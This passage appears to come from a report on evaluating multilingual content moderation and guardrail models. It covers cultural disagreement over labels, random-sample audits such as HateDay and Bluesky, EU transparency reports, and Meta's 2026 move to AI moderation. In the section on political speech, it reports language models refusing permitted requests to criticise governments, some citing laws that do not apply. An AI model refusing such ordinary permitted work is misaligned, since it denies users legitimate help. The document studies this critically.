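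Language models aren't yet a good substitute. Saakyan and colleagues trained or prompted four of them to predict how each cultural group would judge a text. On the dataset that covered all four groups, the models didn't reliably beat a baseline that always answered "unsafe". They were a little better at finding texts that divide the groups, with an F1 of up to 0.72 on a balanced test where flagging everything would score 0.67. A service could use such a model to choose which texts to send to its advisers, but shouldn't expect it to find most of the disputed texts.

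### Whose norms to apply

Even with better advice, a service still has to choose which standard to follow. A single global standard is easier to test and explain. It also works when players from Singapore and South Africa share a chat, where a message can't be both blocked and allowed for the same group.

A global moderation standard still reflects the norms of a particular place. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with American labels on 80.6% of posts and with Singaporean labels on 74.7%. On posts where all five raters in a country agreed, GPT-4 still matched more of the American labels (95%) than the Singaporean ones (87%). A supposedly neutral filter may therefore be applying American norms to everyone.

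Abdullahi and colleagues argue for giving regions some sovereignty over what counts as acceptable. But a region's government, majority and minorities may want different standards. BabelSafe takes its rules from laws and official guidelines, while a panel of residents could produce a very different local standard.

Two comments from the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed show why it can be hard to decide whether moderation should follow each community's norms. One criticised the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from countries with more traditional values found it offensive, and none of the eight from the most secular and liberal group did. The other congratulated Uganda on fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from the secular, liberal group called it hateful, compared with one of five from another group. Following each community's norms would protect the church from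 criticism in some places and leave gay people exposed to abuse in others.

Removing whatever any group finds harmful would also be a poor compromise. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those learned from the majority, so that no one's objections are left out. Because their rules can only make a text count as more unsafe, every added group would increase the number of removals. The comment about the church would be removed, along with much other legitimate criticism.

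International human rights law can limit both global and local standards. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, uses it this way, relying on the right to freedom of expression in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and on UN principles that companies should respect human rights even when local demands conflict with those rights. It holds that platforms should allow sharp criticism of governments but remove incitement to violence. A service could adapt its rules on swearing or teasing to local taste within those limits.

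The approach provides a lot of guidance on political speech but little on whether "maar dunga" is a threat or a joke, so the studio would still need people who understand its players. A company that follows the UN principles over a national law may also face fines or lose access to the country.

### Refusals to criticise repressive governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) provides new evidence on the risks of local standards. In March 2026, it tested ten language models from six companies by asking each to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. All the requests were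 in English and came from an Australian internet address.

On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Some refusals referred to national law. When asked for a flyer against the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it couldn't produce content that violated the country's ban on insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia, where that ban doesn't apply. The Board cautions that a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of why it refused.

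The gap didn't appear for every kind of request. The models refused to give a political opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence. The models also differed widely from one another, and some wrote critical material about every government.

The study can't show that the laws caused the refusals. It covers only ten places, which the researchers chose deliberately, and the restrictive ones differ from the others in many ways besides their laws. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate even though it protects political speech, perhaps because the models treat anything connected with China as sensitive. Models may also have learned to avoid helping with protests that could put people in danger. Many refusals mentioned such risks, and models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for poems.

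Even so, the result counts against the argument that local standards affect only the people who live under them. If a developer trains one model on many countries' rules or habits, a restriction from one country can affect users everywhere, and they may never find out why the model refused. Keeping each country's rules in a separate written policy would reduce this risk, because the service could apply the Thai policy only in Thailand. Social media companies already do something similar when they block a post in only one country. The Board also wants companies to tell users which law or government request led to a refusal.

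A separate policy would limit the restriction to Thailand, but it would still be unfair to people there. They have the most reason to criticise their rulers, and a filter that enforced the local law would silence them more efficiently than the courts can. The case for using local knowledge is much stronger than the case for adopting local law wholesale. A service can learn from Thai speakers what a joke means without adopting the Thai government's view of whether it should be legal.

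The Board's researchers switched off the cloud providers' safety filters, so their results describe the language models behind chatbots and other products, not guardrail models. A deployer could run a similar test on its own filter by writing a few dozen messages that criticize a government, changing only the names of the leader and country, and comparing how often the filter flags each version. It should run the test in its users' languages as well as English, because a filter may treat criticism of a government differently in the language of the people it governs.

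## Measurements on random samples of live text

A few dozen invented messages can show that a filter treats criticism of two governments differently, but not how many real posts it wrongly blocks. Measuring that requires drawing texts at random from live traffic and labeling them. Because every text has the same chance of selection, the rates in the sample estimate the rates in the whole stream. A curated split can't provide such estimates, however large it is, because nobody knows how likely each kind of text was to be included.

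Random sampling requires a lot of labelling when unsafe messages are rare. If 0.7% of messages are unsafe, finding 200 unsafe ones means labelling about 28,600 messages, or almost 86,000 judgements with three people per message. For a recall of 0.90, that gives a margin of error of about four percentage points in one language.

### One day on Twitter

The 0.7% comes from HateDay, a dataset that Tonneau and colleagues drew from all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They removed retweets and randomly sampled 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, or 240,000 in total. Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, although agreement is easy when most tweets are harmless. The share of hateful tweets ranged from 0.2% in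 Kenya to 1.7% in India.

The researchers tested Perspective API, two small general language models, and up to five popular public classifiers per language or country. Average precision was 9.4% on the random samples, compared with 40% on academic hate speech datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short functional tests for known difficulties. The 9.4% is an average over strong and weak models. The table shows the average precision, in percent, of the best model for each sample:

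| Sample | Best model on HateDay | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Perspective API | 40.1 | 37.7 |
| Spanish | Perspective API | 50.9 | 34.1 |
| German | Public classifier | 64.3 | 19.3 |
| Portuguese | Perspective API | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| Indonesian | Perspective API | 65.5 | 11.1 |
| Arabic | Perspective API | 18.7 | 10.2 |
| English | Perspective API | 53–59 | 10.1 |
| Turkish | Perspective API | 31.4 | 6.5 |
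| India | Perspective API | 61.9 | 42.9 |
| Nigeria | Public classifier | 65.7 | 30.9 |
| United States | Perspective API | 53–59 | 12.3 |
| Kenya | Perspective API | 31.6 | 9.1 |

The ranges reflect the two figures the paper gives for Perspective on the English academic data. The five European languages average 23.1% and the other three 9.3%, but English does no better than Arabic. The Kenyan result is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 15%, because the sample contains only 31 hateful tweets.

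### Rare harm or lost skill

Average precision falls as prevalence falls, so part of the gap reflects prevalence rather than skill. A random ordering of tweets would score about 0.7%, and even 9.4% is roughly 13 times that.

But the change in prevalence doesn't fully explain the drop in scores. On the Spanish academic data, one public classifier scored 72.6% and Perspective scored 50.9%. On the random Spanish tweets, the classifier fell to 8.2% and Perspective only to 34.1%. The change in prevalence was the same for both models, so the classifier must have lost much more of its ability to tell hateful tweets from others. It was probably trained on data similar to the academic test data.

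Many of the errors come from offensive tweets, which swear or insult without attacking a group. They were 2.5 times as common as hateful tweets in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. On average, they made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. If the game studio's policy bans insults as well as hate, a flag on "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" is correct, and precision would be higher than these figures suggest.

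Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hateful remarks to criticise them, or replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation. In 10 of the 12 samples, attacks on political groups were over-represented among the hateful tweets that models missed.

For each sample, Tonneau and colleagues compared the groups that existing academic datasets focus on with the groups that hateful tweets actually attacked. Detection was better where the two matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data had a correlation of −0.47 with detection performance, which could be due to chance. More data therefore doesn't seem to help much if it covers the wrong groups.

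This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just 12 samples and the English and American ones share their academic data. Perspective, the best model in ten of them, is a commercial tool that may not be trained on academic datasets. Political hate may also be harder to recognise because it resembles ordinary political criticism. Still, the studio can easily check whether a filter's training data covers the groups that its own players insult.

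### The same day under a different definition

Measured prevalence also depends on the policy. A follow-up study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), applied Twitter's own rules on hateful conduct to 540,000 tweets from the same day. Those rules covered attacks on groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or gender, whereas HateDay also counted attacks on political groups. Under Twitter's rules, hate averaged 0.29% across the eight languages. In German, where politics accounted for 66% of the hate in HateDay, prevalence fell from 1.0% to 0.25%.

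The definition of hate speech also affects which model scores best. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024) introduced a representative sample of Nigerian tweets and a model adapted to them. On HateDay's Nigerian tweets, that model had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. However, HateDay's labelling guidelines partly follow the definition that the Nigerian model learned. Under Twitter's rules, Perspective scored higher, but only 5%. This second result rests on 51 hateful tweets and doesn't show that local training is useless, but it does suggest that much of the local model's lead came from the overlap between its definition and the test's.

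### How much people would have to read

With precision this low, automatic removal would delete many legitimate posts, so Tonneau and colleagues asked how much human review would be necessary if models only selected the tweets to read. The share of all tweets that people have to read is

share read = recall × prevalence / precision

They found that catching more than 80% of hate would require people to read at least 10% of all tweets. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful, that corresponds to a precision of 5.6%, or about 18 tweets read for each hateful one. Reading 10% of tweets would catch 70% to 90% of hate in most samples, but only 40% in the Turkish sample. Reading 1% would catch 20% to 40% in most samples.

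Whether moderators can review 10% of posts depends on the size of the service. That share is 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. At 100 tweets an hour, the rate assumed in the follow-up, reviewing the English tweets would take about 6,400 people working eight hours a day. *NaijaHate* estimates that catching 60% of hate on Nigerian Twitter would require reviewing about 10,000 flagged tweets a day, which 13 people could do at the same rate. For the studio, reading 10% of a million messages at that rate would take 1,000 hours.

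A service can reduce the harm faster by reviewing the most visible posts first. In the follow-up, two thirds of hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, and the most popular 11% drew 80% of all such engagement with hateful tweets. The researchers simulated a review queue ordered by both hatefulness and early engagement. Preventing 80% of the engagement with hate in eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators if three people read each tweet, at a cost of 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. With one reader per tweet, it would take about 7,200 moderators and cost 2.6% of revenue. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets, with three readers per tweet, would cost 16.6% of revenue.

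Tonneau and colleagues also simulated the staffing that the company had reported, with 31% of moderators working on hate. The simulated moderation prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate across six languages, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. They conclude that persistent hate reflects how platforms allocate resources rather than technical limits.

The simulation only partly supports that conclusion. It ranks tweets by their first ten minutes of engagement and then counts that engagement as prevented, although people have already seen the tweets by then. It also assumes that moderators recognise and remove every hateful tweet they read, but its three-reader assumption probably overstates the cost. Ranking by reach would help much less in a game, because everyone in a match sees a message within seconds.

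### Newer models on random posts

HateDay tested models that were public in August 2024. Platforms also have private models and information about each user's history, which could make their moderation more accurate than the test results. The test put the general language models at a disadvantage. The prompt didn't define hate, and each tweet's score was the share of three runs that labeled it hateful, which left only four possible scores for ranking 20,000 tweets.

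In the follow-up, GPT-5.1 received a written definition but still achieved high recall only with very low precision. The prompt may have caused some of the false alarms, because it included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as a form of hate, which is broader than the direct attacks in the labelling rules.

More recent models do better on another platform. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its posts and moderation labels. The posts contain text and often images. The researchers labelled 1,000 random posts under Bluesky's policy and judged 2.7% unsafe. Of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already flagged, they judged 83.7% unsafe.

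The table compares seven systems on the two sets. The models received Bluesky's policy. The published rates for the random posts fit a scored set of 988, with 24 unsafe, which is the basis for the counts here:

| System | F1, flagged posts | Unsafe random posts caught (of 24) | Safe random posts wrongly flagged (of 964) | F1, random posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.92 | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
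| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.92 | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.92 | 20 | 46 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.92 | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.73 | 12 | 62 | 0.24 |
| Shieldstral (3B) | 0.91 | 23 | 315 | 0.13 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 0.91 | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |

The scores on flagged posts are almost useless for choosing a model, because flagging every post in that set gives an F1 of 0.91. On those scores, Shieldstral looks as good as Bluesky's system and nearly as good as Gemini, but on random posts it wrongly flags about a third of the safe ones. A higher threshold would reduce these false positives, but Shieldstral would probably also miss some of the 23 unsafe posts it now catches.

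Testing on curated safe posts can also understate a model's false positive rate. The study includes 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities, and Gemini 3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 flagged none of them. On ordinary safe posts, the models' false positive rates were 1.3%, 2.3% and 3.2%, respectively.

A random sample contains mostly safe texts, so it measures false positives much more precisely than recall. Gemini caught 16 of the 24 unsafe texts, a recall of 67% with a 95% interval of 47% to 82%. The results are therefore good evidence that Shieldstral flags too much at this setting, but very weak evidence that Gemini catches more than GPT-5.6. They also combine all languages, so they don't show how the models handle Hindi or Arabic.

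### Checking a system already in use

In the full sample of 1,000 posts, Bluesky's own moderation had flagged six of the 27 unsafe ones with no false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.36. Majumdar and colleagues put Bluesky's F1 at 0.22, so they overstate the best model's advantage when they say that its F1 of 0.60 is nearly three times as high.

Even so, Bluesky missed most of the harmful posts. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same six catches out of 27, a recall of 22% with a 95% interval of 11% to 41%. All six were in the categories that software labels automatically, which are sexual and graphic images and self-harm. Bluesky caught none of the 17 posts in the categories that matter most for a text filter, such as rudeness, intolerance and threats. Those categories depend mainly on human moderators, who usually see such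 posts only after somebody reports them.

The audit also shows how to correct for a sample that isn't random. The researchers drew 1,000 posts in nearly equal numbers from nine Bluesky labels and measured a precision of 83.7%. But the porn label accounts for about 7.4 million of the 10.4 million posts with these labels, and all 111 sampled posts with that label were unsafe. Weighting each label by its true frequency raises the precision to about 95%. Precision for the "rude" label was only 51%, partly because the annotators saw replies without the posts they answered.

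The studio can use the same method by sampling flagged and passed messages separately. Suppose its filter flags 20,000 of a million messages. Moderators read 1,000 of these and find 350 unsafe, which suggests 7,000 correct flags. They also read 4,000 of the 980,000 passed messages and find 12 unsafe, which suggests 2,940 misses. Recall would be

7,000 / (7,000 + 2,940) ≈ 0.70

The estimated number of misses is based on just 12 messages, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 58% to 82%. Reading more flagged messages would hardly narrow that range. To narrow it, the studio would have to spend most of its reviewing time on messages that the filter passed, nearly all of which are harmless.

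### Chatbot traffic and flag rates

Twitter and Bluesky posts are public, but conversations with chatbots are usually private, so outside researchers can't sample them in the same way. Collections of real prompts such as ToxicChat reflect the users of whichever service supplied them.

A company can learn something from its own traffic without labelling anything, by counting how often its filter flags a text. With π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

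flag rate = π × r + (1 − π) × f

If a filter flags 0.5% of prompts and harmful prompts are rare, its false positive rate can't be much above 0.5%, even if every flag is wrong. But the flag rate doesn't measure recall. A filter that catches 90% of harmful prompts when 0.3% of prompts are harmful can have the same flag rate as one that catches 10% when 2% are harmful. A low flag rate reported from production therefore shows that the filter rarely interrupts users, but not that it catches most harmful prompts.

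Flag rates by language are still a useful early warning. If the smaller HaloGuard 1.0 model behaved on live Hindi prompts as it did on the benchmark, it would flag more than two thirds of them, and its operator would notice on the first day. But a filter that can't process romanised Hindi might flag very few messages, and its operator could mistake this for a lack of harmful content until somebody read the messages it had passed.

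## Records of how platforms moderate across languages

Large platforms know much more than outsiders about how their filters perform, because they can see every flag, removal and appeal. EU law now requires them to publish some of these records. The figures cover whole systems for moderating social media posts, which combine classifiers, software that matches known content and human reviewers, so they don't measure the performance of a single guardrail model.

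### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires an annual report on content moderation. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* says this report includes the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Under Article 42, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months, describe their moderators' linguistic expertise, and give the accuracy indicators "broken down by each official language of the Member States".

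Hindi, Arabic and Turkish aren't among the EU's 24 official languages, so a platform can comply fully with the Digital Services Act's reporting rules without publishing its accuracy in them. Checkstep's *User languages and the Digital Services Act*, a blog post by a moderation company, quotes a rule that the accuracy figures for the official languages exclude violations found only in images. That makes sense, since a nude photo has no language, but to apply the exclusion a platform has to record which part of a post broke its policies.

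Until common templates took effect on 1 July 2025, each platform chose its own format and definitions for its transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Platforms use the templates to report accuracy, precision and recall in each language, and the first of these reports came out in February 2026. Platforms must also send a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision to a public database. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the reports and the database now use the same categories, so researchers can check one against the other.

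### Facebook's figures for 24 languages

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025, before the common templates. Its measure of accuracy is the automation overturn rate, the percentage of content that software acted on and Meta later restored. The table shows this rate for 12 languages, with the number of reviewers that Facebook and Instagram share:

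| Language | Automation overturn rate | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 343 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 3,045 |
| German | 18.5% | 635 |
| French | 15.7% | 606 |
| English | 10.7% | 310 |
| Latvian | 10.2% | 3 |
| Polish | 9.7% | 135 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |
| Irish | 6.3% | 0 |
| Romanian | 6.0% | 84 |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 13 |

The overturn rate is not a reliable measure of errors. If it were, Facebook's software would be almost four times as reliable in Slovenian as in Italian, and more reliable in languages with very few reviewers. The six languages with more than 300 reviewers have an average overturn rate of 17.5%. Of the six with fewer than 20, Maltese is an exception, and the other five average 7.4%.

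A likelier explanation is that Meta finds fewer of its mistakes in small languages. Leaving aside posts restored without an appeal and restorations that were themselves mistakes,

overturn rate = share of removals that are wrong × share of those that users appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

A filter that makes more errors can have a lower overturn rate if users appeal a smaller share of them and appeals succeed less often. Suppose 20% of removals in a large language are wrong, users appeal 60% of those, and 90% of the appeals succeed. Then 10.8% of all removals are overturned. If 30% of removals in a small language are wrong, but users appeal only 30% of those and 60% of the appeals succeed, the rate is 5.4%. Meta says that not all errors lead to restoration and calls the measure approximate.

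The report doesn't give the number of removals per language, so the high Maltese figure could be based on very few posts. The overall rate for Facebook and Instagram combined is 4.1%, which is lower than the Facebook rate for any of the 24 languages. It must therefore include a lot of content outside the language table, such as Instagram posts, and can't be used as an average over languages.

### Appeals by type of content

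The overturn rate also depends on what people post. These figures are for all posts that Facebook removed in the EU in the same six months, whether software or a person made the decision:

| Rule | Posts removed | Removed by automation | Restored, per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 94% | 55 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.36 million | 15% | 17 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 49% | 12 |
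| Violence and incitement | 0.68 million | 11% | 16 |

Facebook restored posts far more often after appeals about nudity than after appeals about hate. A language whose speakers share more photos could therefore have a higher overturn rate even if the software classified its text correctly every time. Facebook automated moderation least for threats of violence, the category closest to the game studio's problem.

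Facebook received about nine appeals for every 100 posts it removed, some of them about earlier removals. Around nine in ten removals therefore went unchallenged, and the report has no estimate of how many of those were wrong.

Appeals can also reveal missed violations, because a user who reports a post can ask for another review if Facebook leaves it up. Facebook received 1.9 million such requests about ordinary posts and removed about 190,000 posts as a result. These figures exclude threats that nobody reported.

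The studio could fill part of this gap with its own audit. Suppose it removes 2,000 Hindi messages in a month and restores 100 on appeal, an overturn rate of 5%. Hindi-speaking moderators then review a random 200 of the other 1,900 and find 40 wrongful removals. That suggests about 380 more mistakes among the 1,900, for a total of about 480 wrongful removals, or 24%.

### The first harmonised reports

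Other platforms defined error differently. X's *DSA Transparency Report*, which predates the common templates, measures it by the number of appeals and successful appeals, broken down by country and type of action instead of language. It lists 1,275 moderators worldwide, of whom 1,117 have English as their primary working language, 15 Spanish, five Portuguese and one Italian. Others have one of these as a secondary working language, including 41 with Spanish and two with Italian.

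The templates were supposed to make such reports comparable. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first harmonised reports from eight platforms, along with 630 million statements of reasons from the database. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 languages, while X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which is listed as reporting 22 languages in one place and as reporting by country in another.

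Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language. A figure for Belgium combines posts in Dutch, French and German, and one for Germany includes posts in Turkish and Arabic. Snapchat said that it doesn't generally track the language of content, so it may not be able to calculate the figures that the law requires.

The overall figures raise another problem. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine how common violations were in the content that a platform measured. If a is accuracy, p precision, r recall and π the share of violating content, then

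1 − a = π × ((1 − r) + r × (1 − p) / p)

The last column of this table solves the equation for π, assuming that each platform calculated all three figures on the same content:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | about 2% or less |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
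| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (over 100%) |

Violations can't make up 96% of everything on TikTok, so the company probably measured its systems on content that they or its users had already flagged. Facebook's figures fit a much broader range of content. TikTok's recall of 93.8% and Facebook's 52% therefore don't show that TikTok misses a smaller share of violations. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of content, although they could be averages over several systems or countries.

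A filter that flagged nothing would have matched YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% on the same content. The reported recall of 0.15% is so low that it more likely reflects an odd way of counting than the real performance of YouTube's software.

TikTok's reported moderation accuracy fell from 99.2% in the first half of 2025 to 91.8% in the second half. The first figure comes from the company's own announcement of its report (TikTok, 2025), and the second comes from the harmonised report. TikTok's moderation could have become worse, but it is at least as plausible that the way it calculates accuracy changed.

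The reports also conflict with the database. X reported 20.9 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, none of which appear in the database. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on user content, but the database has about 170,000. Facebook's two totals are fairly close, at 172 million and 184 million. However, its report describes extensive automation, while the database lists none of its decisions as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues advise caution in comparing platforms. An operator can't use these reports to identify the best filter for Hungarian.

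### What disputed decisions show

Reversal rates are much higher among decisions that users dispute. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong.

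Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, of which 500 are harmless. Users appeal the removal of 40% of the harmless posts and 5% of the others, so the platform receives 200 justified appeals and 475 unjustified ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses about 30% of the appealed decisions, although only 5% of its removals were wrong. It does not correct the other 300 mistakes, because no one appealed them.

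Users in the EU can take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions in closed cases. Meta reports 491 rulings on Facebook for the same period, of which 295 (60%) went against the platform. It says it implemented the bodies' decisions in 32% of disputes.

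These cases are an even less typical sample, since they come from people who knew about the procedure and were determined enough to use it. Some rulings also don't judge the content. According to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, more than three quarters of the decisions by Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, went against the platforms, including cases the user won by default because the platform didn't send the content. If users won 60 of 100 cases by default and 16 of the other 40 on review, they would win 76% overall, but the reviewers would have disagreed with the platform in only 40% of the cases they could examine.

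Rulings from outside dispute bodies are still useful for finding particular faults, such as a filter that keeps removing the same harmless phrase. Using them to compare languages would require the bodies to publish the language of each case and separate default rulings from the rest.

### Meta's move to AI moderation in 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced it would hand more moderation to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies. Meta (2026) says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang and code words. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta's other examples concern scams, impersonation and stolen accounts.

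None of these results is for a particular language, and none covers hate speech or threats, where slang and local context matter most. A model's coverage of a language is also weak evidence that it works well in that language, as HaloGuard's results in Hindi and Thai show.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it compares each AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only after it has consistently outperformed current methods. Meta also says people make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account.

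Reports based on a Financial Times article suggest a faster change than the announcement did. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that language models had already replaced about half of human review requests and that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. One employee said the models removed or hid harmless posts and had too little oversight. Meta had also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Test results for one model may not apply to another, so each language would need retesting after the switch.

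heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. This is a sensible source of difficult examples, but it favours languages with many appeals and reviewers. Facebook's 2025 figures suggest that it would supply plenty of examples in Spanish and very few in Maltese or Estonian.

Meta continued to cut staff during the change. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May, including jobs on the integrity teams that deal with abuse and disinformation. In July, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's software was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise that people would decide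 such appeals, unless many users never reach a person.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some teams had shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size, and that employees found it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which also reports on the Guardian's article, instead says the teams were cut by a half or two thirds.

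The second account also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase deserves investigation, but a group like this counts the cases it learns about, and it may learn about more as it becomes better known. The totals don't show how many takedowns were wrong, which languages the users wrote in, or whether AI made the decisions.

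Meta denied any political bias. It said that in its latest tests, the newer systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. It also said that users can appeal.

### What the 13% leaves open

Both Meta and its employees could be right. Suppose people and the new system each review the same posts:

| Language of the posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
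|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 640 |
| All other languages | 200 | 230 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 15% more in languages other than English. It also finds 10% more violations overall, but could be finding fewer in those languages. An employee who works on Arabic or Tamil would see the system getting worse while the company's average improved.

The figures also depend on which people Meta used for comparison. A tired contractor who relies on machine translation is much easier to outperform than a fluent reviewer who knows the local jokes. If Meta has its most experienced reviewers decide which verdicts count as mistakes, it needs several of them in each language, but in 2025 it listed three reviewers for Latvian and one for Maltese.

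A relative improvement doesn't show how many mistakes remain either. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision, also a global average, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in 11 or 12 was wrong.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that in one quarter of 2025 the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people posted. This rate divides mistakes by all content instead of by removals, which makes it look much lower. For 200 billion posts, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, an increase that would barely show in a three-month average.

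The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement, but some of the drop could come from a change in measurement, because the company said in March that it would start using AI to measure prevalence in its next reports. A change in measurement can have an effect that large. On Instagram, for example, the same figure rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

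To answer its employees, Meta could publish how often its human moderators and AI make mistakes in each language, measured on random samples of posts like those in HateDay.

### Africa, South Asia and the Arab world

The EU's reporting rules don't cover most of the languages in which critics expect the greatest harm. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, argues that the loss of integrity staff is most dangerous in places such as South Asia, where online abuse has led to offline persecution. APC bases this argument on past failures rather than measurements of the new systems. It also says that Meta plans to replace 90% of its moderation with AI, but The Decoder gives that figure only for some types of content.

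APC cites X as a warning. After the company dismantled much of its trust and safety operation in 2022, researchers found that derogatory terms for gay men became 58% more common and those for transgender people 62% more common. X also reinstated suspended accounts and began selling verification in that period, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the staff cuts.

Human moderation was often poor in these regions before the change. Meta long outsourced work to Sama, a company in Kenya heavily criticized for how it pays and treats its moderators. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, found in its research on North African Arabic that some moderators had to judge posts from across the Arab world, including posts in dialects they didn't understand. A fairer test of a language model on Iraqi slang would compare it with an Iraqi moderator, whom the company could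 also have hired, since the model could well do better than a Moroccan one.

A more accurate filter doesn't help if the rule it enforces rests on a bad translation. In 2024, the Oversight Board examined Meta's treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". Meta removed posts that used the word for anyone on its list of dangerous people, because it treated the word as praise. The Board found that the word has several meanings and often appears in news reports or neutral discussion, so the rule removed a great deal of legitimate speech. A filter that enforced the rule more accurately would have removed even more of it.

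Reducing automation can also affect languages unequally. In April 2025, the Board asked Meta to study the effects of changes to its moderation. National Daily's *Meta replaces human risk assessors with AI* quotes the Board asking whether "reducing its reliance on automated detection" could have uneven consequences, though the article presents the request as a response to greater automation. With less automatic detection, a platform depends more on user reports, which are of little use if nobody on its staff can read the posts.

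In July 2026, the Board tested how language models handle political speech, and it is now investigating their use in moderation. The inquiry would be most useful to speakers of Tamil, Swahili or Moroccan Arabic if it produced error rates for each of their languages. EU law requires these rates only for official EU languages such as Maltese.

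## Reports from teams that built guardrails for particular users

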